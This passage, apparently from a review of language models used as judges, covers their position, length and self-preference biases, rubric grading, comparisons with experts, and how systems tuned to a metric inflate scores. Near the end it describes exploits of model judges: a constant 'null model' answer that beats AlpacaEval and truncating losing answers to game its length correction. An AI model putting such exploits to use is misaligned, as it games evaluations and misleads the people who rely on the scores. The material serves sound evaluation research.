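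The judges easily distinguished real answers from misplaced ones, with average scores 2.0 to 3.5 standard deviations apart. They separated the five models only weakly, but this need not be a failure, since the models are of similar size and people might not have found much difference either. The judges also agreed closely with each other, with an alpha of at least 0.85. However, half of the items used to calculate alpha were misplaced answers, which are easy to mark down, so it probably overstates how well the judges would agree about real answers alone.

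### Position, length and the judge's own writing

The most studied biases can lead a judge to favour an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because the judge or a related model wrote it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives typical sizes of 5% to 15% for position, 10% to 20% for length and 10% to 25% for favouring the same model family. These figures are only a rough guide, because the biases vary a lot between judges and kinds of test.

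To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, then showed the pairs of similar answers to Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. Similar answers are the hardest case, because a judge sees little difference in quality between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges and GPT-4-Turbo had similar position biases, and in the simplest setting the human bias was larger.

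In the same study, models argued for an answer in 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with the number of words, and longer arguments could beat shorter, more truthful ones. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded them with repetition. The padding could mislead all the judges, although GPT-4 was much less susceptible than the others.

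Length bias is harder to measure in ordinary use because longer answers may be better. *InspectorRAGet* found that both human judges and GPT-4 chose the longer answer more often in MT-Bench. The models that usually wrote longer answers, such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were also more capable than those that usually wrote shorter ones, such as Llama and Alpaca. The human judges may share the bias, or they may be rewarding better content.

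In Narayanan's tests on SummEval, the largest judge tended to score summaries differently according to their length, but length explained little of the difference in scores between systems. Differences between systems accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the judge's scores before an adjustment for length, and 36.9% after it.

A judge's preference for its own writing is the hardest of the three biases to establish, because the answers it rates highest may simply be the best. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether GPT-4 had this bias. Liu and colleagues made a better comparison, using summaries that people had already judged. G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than professional writers' summaries, even in the cases where people had preferred the writers' versions. But those people hardly agreed with each other (an alpha of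 0.07), so the size of the bias is unclear.

Newer judges have these biases too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text. Swapping the order of the answers often changed their verdicts, though much more for some models than others. Longer rewrites of an answer with the same meaning swayed the judges even more often. When three models graded their own and each other's answers, they also tended to score their own higher.

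The remedies differ in how well they are likely to work, and much of the evidence on recent models is indirect. Judging each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, works with any judge because the effect of position cancels out. Swapping doesn't make the judge better at telling the answers apart, though, so a judge with a strong position bias will produce many ties.

Adjusting scores for length is riskier. In *RECOM*, the models' average answers ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, although all the models had been told to stay under 50. On BERTScore precision, which compares word vectors, the largest difference between two models was 0.63 standard deviations before Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length and 0.09 after. If the longer answers were better because they contained more, the adjustment removed a real difference. BERTScore is not a model judge, but adjusting a judge's scores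 for length carries the same risk.

Researchers can also use a judge from a different developer, or a panel of several judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which panels reduced the biases of individual judges, but a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share.

Giving the judge a reference answer, where one exists, may be the most effective remedy. Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and a small Qwen3 model as matchers, which check whether an answer agrees with the reference. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed from one matcher to another, and none of the matchers seemed to favour its own answers. The researchers did not test answers designed to fool the matcher, such as ones that name several possibilities at once.

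### How widely researchers use and check model judges

Model judges spread quickly, and 46% of text-generation papers used them in 2025. Yang and colleagues measured this by having three language models read 14,171 conference papers and decide by majority vote which methods each paper used. A fourth model then checked the results. On a sample of 110 papers, the final labels matched human labels in 95% of cases for model judges and 90% for human evaluation. These errors are too small to cast doubt on the rise of model judges, but they make the fall in human evaluation, from 51% to 43%, less certain.

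Human evaluation fell sharply in question answering as model judges spread, but fell less in dialogue and summarisation. Translation papers hardly used model judges before 2025, and only 26% of them included human evaluation. After adjusting for other factors, papers on translation or question answering were about half as likely as others to report human evaluation.

Researchers have mostly added newer metrics to the old overlap metrics instead of replacing them. More than 80% of translation papers still report BLEU, which is also the most common automatic metric for dialogue. ROUGE and BERTScore dominate summarisation. Yang and colleagues attribute the continued use of overlap metrics partly to datasets that come with a single reference answer, which makes an overlap score easy to compute.

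Of the 679 papers in the survey that used a model as a judge, 254 (37%) also reported a comparison with human judges. In 2025 alone, 46% of all papers used a model judge and 16% reported such a comparison, so about a third of those that used a judge checked it against people. The survey's figure of under 8% is lower because it is a share of all 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025, including years when almost nobody used a model judge.

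Another 179 papers used both model judges and human evaluation but didn't compare the results. In about three quarters of these, people and models rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have made the comparison with data they already had.

Where researchers did compare a judge's scores with human scores, agreement depended on what the judge assessed. In 70 papers that people read in detail, correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but for fluency and coherence the median was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between papers. Agreement on overall quality is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can identify what is wrong with an answer. The low agreement on fluency may be partly because current models differ little in fluency.

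## Questions that need experts: rubrics and how model judges compare with specialists

Few people can tell whether medical advice is safe or a legal argument is sound. Experts who can are busy and expensive, so researchers look for ways to use less of their time. Experts can write a rubric once, listing what a good answer should contain, and a model can then check every new answer against it. Alternatively, a model can judge the answers on its own, and experts check only some of its verdicts.

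### How a rubric works

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. Suppose a parent asks, "My two-year-old has swallowed a button battery but seems fine. What should I do?" A doctor might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the parent to take the child to an emergency department at once | +10 |
| Explains that the battery can cause burns even if the child seems well | +5 |
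| Says not to make the child vomit | +5 |
| Suggests waiting at home to see whether the battery passes | −8 |

A chatbot replies, "Take her to the emergency department now, because the battery can burn her insides even if she seems fine. If the queue is long, go home and see whether it passes." A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply earns 10 points for sending the child to hospital and 5 for the warning about burns, but loses 8 for the suggestion to go home. That makes 7 out of 20, or 35%. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 75%.

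The doctor still supplies the medical judgement in this procedure by choosing the criteria and deciding how much each one matters. The judge only has to check whether the reply says that button batteries are dangerous, not whether that is true. Once the rubric exists, the judge can use it to grade any number of chatbots at little cost. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has experts write grading guidance and a program apply it when testing whether models can give useful instructions for scientific work.

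### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on it, according to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Some criteria are specific to one conversation, like those for the battery. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations. The judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

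To let others check a judge, OpenAI published 29,511 pairs of a reply and a consensus criterion. Between two and five physicians labelled each pair "met" or "not met". The usual measure of agreement with these labels is macro F1. For the label "met", F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria actually met that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

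Li and colleagues report that agreement between models and physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and agreement between physicians from 0.569 to 0.730. The model judge therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. Agreement between physicians shows only how well a single physician does, though Li and colleagues treat it as the most a judge can achieve.

The check also covers only the general criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) gives some idea of how much scores on the specific criteria depend on the judge. It replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and compared Gemma's scores for one chatbot with those that OpenAI had published. Gemma's scores were higher on the specific criteria and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. No single correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's, so the paper did not compare its own results with published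 HealthBench scores.

### What a rubric misses

An answer gains or loses points only for what the rubric's writers thought to include. A reply that met all three positive criteria for the battery question but added "Give her a proper meal before you leave" would score 100%, even though the meal would delay treatment and a child who may need an anaesthetic should have an empty stomach.

Some newer tests add a check for this. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, uses three model judges that apply the rubric one criterion at a time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* explains that the current version also compares each document with its sources. Work that passes every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. The comparison catches invented facts but misses bad advice that doesn't contradict a source.

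Adding up points also assumes that good parts of an answer can make up for bad ones. The reply that scored 35% is arguably worse than no reply, since a tired parent might follow its last sentence. GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning about professional documents, avoids this assumption by giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for the task. If a task has 12 criteria and a model meets each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass the task only 32% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reported that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2%, a score that could come from a model that gets most details right.

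A more basic objection is that experts may be unable to say in advance what makes an answer good. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, cite work in which rubrics were much less accurate than direct comparison of two answers, especially in fields that need a lot of expertise. They therefore had doctors compare answers using their own judgement.

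### GDPval: from experts to judges in a year

OpenAI also used direct comparison to test models on professional work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks involve producing work such as a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a legal memo, and take a professional about seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

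Each comparison took over an hour. The team collected nine per task for each model, or 1,980 in all, about a year of full-time work for one person. That is too much work to repeat for every new model, so the same paper offered an automated grader based on GPT-5.

The team counted agreement as 1 if two graders gave the same verdict, 0 if they chose opposite winners and 0.5 if only one of them called a tie. The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the 5-point difference is larger than it looks. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8.

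The grader also agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with models' known preference for their own answers. This is a serious weakness in a benchmark meant to compare the strongest models, including OpenAI's. The team still recommended human comparison and did not consider the grader a full substitute for it. They also excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, for example because it could not go online or had trouble with sounds other than speech.

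Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which model judges make the comparisons. In June 2026, it introduced a rotating panel of leading models as judges and set human performance at 1,000 points on the Elo scale. Elo ratings work like Bradley–Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points.

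By October 2026 a small, cheap model was comparing models' work with the experts'. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and gave it a rubric for each task, which the professionals in 2025 did not have. As a check, two other small models made the same comparisons, and any two of the three agreed on 72% to 77% of verdicts. Their agreement doesn't show whether professionals would agree with them. The original paper's comparison with professionals doesn't help much either, because it tested a different grader on the work of 2025 models.

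### Doctors and model judges

Several studies from 2026 compare newer judges directly with specialists. Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, during one week in June. They had OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answer the questions. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, rating them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria.

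The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other three systems. Ranking four systems on five qualities means ordering 30 pairs of systems, six for each quality. The table shows each judge's average Kendall's tau with the physicians' ranking and the implied number of correctly ordered pairs.

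| Judge | Average tau | Pairs ordered as the physicians did, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Panel of models | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

A coin toss would order 15 pairs correctly on average. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly for accuracy and clinical usefulness, whereas the physicians ranked them last on every quality. Combining the judges did not help. Every judge reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did, so one judge's bias may have dominated the panel.

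Some of the disagreement means little. For instance, the physicians hardly distinguished Claude from Gemini on accuracy, so a judge that reversed those two made no clear mistake. The physicians also didn't agree closely with each other. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of checking. Like model judges, they favored longer answers. For accuracy and completeness, every system won more often than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

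OpenEvidence also carried out the survey, although outside researchers planned and did the analysis. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the comparisons. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, but the tool also came first among those without. Feng and colleagues mention another study that found general-purpose models better than specialised tools. Its 12 physicians, all from one institution, scored each answer separately against a standard rubric. The two studies also used different questions, so the grading method may not explain the contradiction, but experts' verdicts evidently depend on how researchers collect them.

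Reviews of the medical literature are more favourable to model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies and finds that, where researchers checked judges against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. The review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues suggests that this variation depends on how structured the task is. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as clinical documentation, but from 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. Thirteen of the 49 studies in that review involved no human experts, and 27 used only GPT models as judges. If a GPT model also wrote the answers, the judge may have the same facts wrong and miss the errors.

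### Law students and model judges

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 was given the facts of each case and wrote an assessment. Some prompts explained the Court's usual four steps: asking whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students and three models then rated how fully each assessment covered each step, from 1 to 5, using the Court's own reasoning as a reference.

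The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. However, each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid.

That may be too harsh. Most of the students' ratings were 4 or 5, which lowers alpha even when people largely agree, and any two students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But ratings with so little variation are a poor test of a judge. If an alpha of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then probably reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. The best judge's 0.33 is less disappointing by that standard, though the weakest judge's 0.16 is still poor.

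The students and the model judges also ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order, but they differed more on where the reasoning was weak. The students found most fault with the last step, in which the Court weighs free expression against other interests, while the model judges tended to mark down the step about legitimate aims. In one case, about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of photocopied material for hidden messages. The model's assessment missed this practical point. A model judge that overrates this kind of reasoning may be adequate for choosing a prompt, but it would be a bad guide for a lawyer deciding whether to trust an argument.

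### Research reports and research proposals

In one comparison, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, had an automated system carry out small research projects and write reports. They then recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five different people compare each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also chose the report that most experts preferred in eight of the ten pairs.

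A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority opinion, so this result does not mean that the model was a better judge than the experts. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of experts prefer the same report. Two experts picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. Such a judge is still useful for predicting which report most experts would prefer. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so it could easily be no better than one more expert.

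Models did much worse at judging research that nobody had carried out yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores.

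At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, this rose to 68%, counting only preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The discussions revealed differences of opinion about which techniques would work, but also simple misreadings. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels.

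The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Strong general ability does not seem to be enough for this task.

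The models failed partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, although Baig and colleagues had told both the models and the researchers not to. This happened when both proposals answered the same question, and removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

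The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs selected for a clear preference. On ordinary pairs of proposals, the researchers' judgments were an unreliable standard. When the team announced *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had been given a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. A test that gave both more time might show a different gap.

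### When the experts are wrong

All these studies count a disagreement with the experts as the judge's mistake. That assumption failed in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics research. Specialists supplied the problems and the solutions. Many answers were formulas, which can be written in several equivalent ways. The team considered having a model judge compare them but decided this would add another source of error, so they asked for numerical results instead, which are easy to compare with the key.

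GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The team at first thought it had got several more wrong, but the specialists rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases.

Such errors can be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. In one run, the grader rejected a model's answers to 98 of them. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing those 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The study also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter.

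Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that a key has 5 errors in 100 questions, and that models answer those five correctly and make their own mistakes elsewhere. Each model then has five correct answers marked wrong, and these make up a larger share of its lost points when it makes fewer mistakes of its own.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own mistakes | 30 | 2 |
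| Disagreements with the key | 35 | 7 |
| Share of disagreements that are the key's fault | 14% | 71% |
| Score according to the key | 65% | 93% |
| True score | 70% | 98% |

When the weak model disagrees with the experts, it is nearly always wrong, whereas most of the strong model's disagreements come from expert mistakes. Agreement with people is therefore a good measure of a model only while people make fewer mistakes than the model. After that, the disagreements are more useful as a list of answers for experts to recheck.

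Checking only the disagreements creates a bias, because any error that Astra shared with a specialist would have counted as correct and gone unchecked. The corrected score for Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. The audit removed faulty questions that a model had apparently failed but kept any that it had apparently passed, so the true score could be lower than 79%.

Experts who disagree about a research proposal can't settle the dispute by redoing a calculation, as physicists can, and the same is often true of medical or legal advice. So when a model disagrees with the TASTE labels, the test can't show whether the model judged poorly or detected something the researchers missed. Experts could read the model's reasons and decide whether to change their minds, as the TASTE researchers did with each other, but they might be persuaded by a wrong argument. A firmer test would be to carry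 out both proposals and see which produces better research, but that would take months for each pair, and someone would still have to judge the results.

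## What happens when systems are tuned to the score

Researchers usually validate a metric on outputs that weren't produced to score well on it. Once the metric is in regular use, developers keep the versions of their systems that score highest, or train systems directly to raise the score. Scores then rise partly because the output improves and partly because these practices also favor output that the metric rates too highly.

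### How selection favours a metric's mistakes

Suppose a system writes several translations of a passage and a program keeps the one with the highest metric score. The translations' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric adds an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. The metric's correlation with true quality is then 0.71. With *n* candidates, the winner's score is on average this far above that of a typical candidate:

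lead = √(10² + 10²) × E(n)

E(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. True differences and errors contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Averaging over many passages does not remove this luck, because the program tends to pick an overrated candidate each time.

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a bad translation, 20 points below average, but the metric scores it 80 points above average. The table compares the winner with an average candidate.

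| Candidates | Metric score, random error only | True quality, random error only | True quality with the rare bad translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +22 | +11 | +11 |
| 100 | +35 | +18 | +14 |
| 1,000 | +46 | +23 | −4 |
| 10,000 | +54 | +27 | −20 |

The bad translations lower the metric's correlation with quality only from 0.71 to 0.68, so an ordinary validation would hardly detect them. But a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the program will pick one if it's there. Training a system to raise its score can have the same effect, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common regardless of why they score well.

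This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives this version along with the economist Charles Goodhart's own, which is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

The popular version is too strong for the third column of the table, where the metric exaggerates the improvement but quality still rises. Goodhart's version describes only a tendency, without specifying how much selection a measure can withstand. Neither version implies that anyone cheated. A developer who honestly picks the best-scoring of 100 candidates gets the same inflated score as one who set out to exploit the metric.

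### A translation system trained on metrics

The clearest recent case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model that Tencent entered in the 2025 WMT competition. It came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. The exception was English to Bhojpuri, where people also rated it very low. Kocmi and colleagues report that the human evaluation placed it in the top group for only three pairs, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

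The table shows human scores out of 100 for five of the pairs. The places count professional translations where the organisers had them, and a range of places means the scores did not clearly separate the systems.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
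| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

The Arabic result probably has a separate cause. Lavie and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that several other systems also scored below 5. The automatic ranking did not reflect the dialect error.

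Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size. It was in the top group for ten language pairs among the entries with public weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Training on metrics may well have improved its translations while raising its scores even more.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training caused the discrepancy. Tencent used GRPO, which scores several of a model's outputs for the same input and trains the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward combined XCOMET-XXL, a large metric trained on human scores, with GEMBA, which here prompted DeepSeek V3, a language model, to rate translations. The automatic ranking used similar metrics. For most language pairs, it averaged three trained metrics, including a smaller XCOMET, and two GEMBA judges based on GPT-4.1 and Command A.

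The individual scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* support this explanation. For both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but both prompted judges rated Gemini higher. One of those judges, Command A, scored the two systems only 0.1 points apart for Czech, so this is weak evidence that prompted judges are less affected by tuning. They may just have been less similar to the judge in Tencent's reward than the trained metrics were to XCOMET-XXL.

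The organisers had warned that averaging several metrics would not fully solve the problem, because trained metrics often agree with each other and some teams had also trained on GEMBA. Other systems fell in the human ranking too, and at least some of them had used metrics for training or for choosing among candidate translations.

Systems tuned to the score also affected tests of the metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left these systems out, COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

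A system trained on XCOMET learns to produce output that XCOMET overrates. COMET-22 probably overrates much of the same output, because the two metrics have similar designs and training data. This training doesn't particularly push a system to match the wording of a reference, so it should not affect BLEU in the same way. The smaller set of systems also differs in other ways, but if it had simply been easier to rank, BLEU's agreement should have risen too.

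### Longer answers on AlpacaEval

Chatbot developers can also tune to a model judge. In AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with baseline answers. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability the judge gives that its answer is better. The test's creators randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for the judge's bias towards longer ones, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. They had designed the test for developing one model, Alpaca. When others began to use it as a leaderboard, it became clear that systems could exploit the length bias far more than the human preference would suggest.

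Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much the score changed when they told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A GPT-4 Turbo model, which was also the baseline, had a win rate of 22.9% with concise answers, 50.0% with its usual ones and 64.3% with detailed ones.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It fits the judge's past verdicts with a logistic regression:

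probability of a win = logistic(model + length + instruction)

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The model term represents how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off, since an answer that is already much longer gains little from more words. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

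Suppose that for one question the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is 0. The sum is 0.2, which gives the chatbot a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the chatbot was ahead only because its answer was longer.

With the correction, the GPT-4 Turbo model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Leaderboard rankings also changed. One open model, named for picking the best of 16 candidate answers, fell eight places, and a GPT-4 version with answers less than half as long rose 20. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. The shift doesn't prove that developers did so on purpose, since training on people's preferences can also make answers longer.

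The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues note that style may also influence Arena voters.

Correcting for length created a new way to game the score. A developer could cut an answer to a few characters whenever it was worse than the baseline's and leave the others alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many wins if the answers were as long as the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty to reduce how much the regression attributes to length, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

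Ordinary changes in length also still affect the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length that a small Llama model was told to aim for, and the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports the most extreme result. A "null model" that ignores the question and always gives the same irrelevant answer won more than four in five comparisons on AlpacaEval, even with the length correction, and got top scores on two other tests with model judges. The corrected win rate had agreed almost perfectly with human votes across ordinary chatbots, but none of those had been designed to cheat this way. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would have noticed the problem, but the paper warns that a developer could use language models to write cheating answers that are harder to spot.

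### Tuning to human votes

On Chatbot Arena, human users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. An answer that ignores the question would do badly, but developers can still try many versions of a model and publish the one that voters like best.

Singh and colleagues examined about two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let some developers test several versions privately without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

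Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model can raise the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. If each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. This error disappears if the Arena collects fresh votes after the release, but an advantage from a style that voters like remains, whether or not that style makes the answers more useful.

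Developers can also train on the Arena's questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard takes its questions from the Arena but uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the trained model would have gained with human voters.

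Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals, and they disclose this in the paper. The Arena's operators told TechCrunch that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to submit more did not mean another was treated unfairly. Equal access would answer the complaint about fairness, but a developer who tests 27 versions would still have a better chance of a lucky score than one who tests two.

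### Which remedies help

Hidden test questions prevent developers from memorising answers or training on the test, but they do little against tuning to a metric, because the metric makes the same mistakes on new questions. WMT's 2025 texts were new to all participants, and Shy-hunyuan-MT still topped the automatic ranking.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. This works best if the evaluation metric makes different mistakes from the training metric. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and only random errors, the winner's true quality is 18 points above average, but the metric that picked it gives it 35. A second metric with independent errors would give it the correct 18 on average. If half of the variance of the second metric's errors came from mistakes it shared with the first, it would give 27. Switching to another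 metric trained on similar data may therefore remove only part of the inflation.

Changing the judge has the same limitation, but it can show when a result depends on one judge. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent scores its newest translation models mainly with its own method, TransRubric, which averages judgments from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among the systems that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first, 2.0 points ahead of the next. It came fourth when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, although the top four were within 0.6 points of each other. Its first place under TransRubric may partly reflect a judge's preference for its own writing. Under both methods, Tencent's largest new model led the systems that don't reason before answering, which makes that result more convincing, but its lead was only 0.4 points with GPT-OSS-120B.

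For leaderboards with human voters, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and letting each developer test perhaps three versions privately at a time. In the example of equally good versions, the best of three would score about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. But a developer could still test many versions in successive groups of three, so the limit would not be enough unless every score were also published.

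Human evaluation is the most reliable remedy when it covers the final systems and developers can't use the results to choose what to submit. WMT plans to do this in 2026 by having people judge nearly every entry after the deadline. The evaluation has to be repeated because developers can train the next metrics and systems on the scores that WMT releases.

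## Using a few human judgements to correct many automatic ones

Researchers can score every output automatically and have people judge a random sample of the same outputs. They can then compare the two sets of scores on that sample to estimate how far off the automatic average is.

### Estimating the average error

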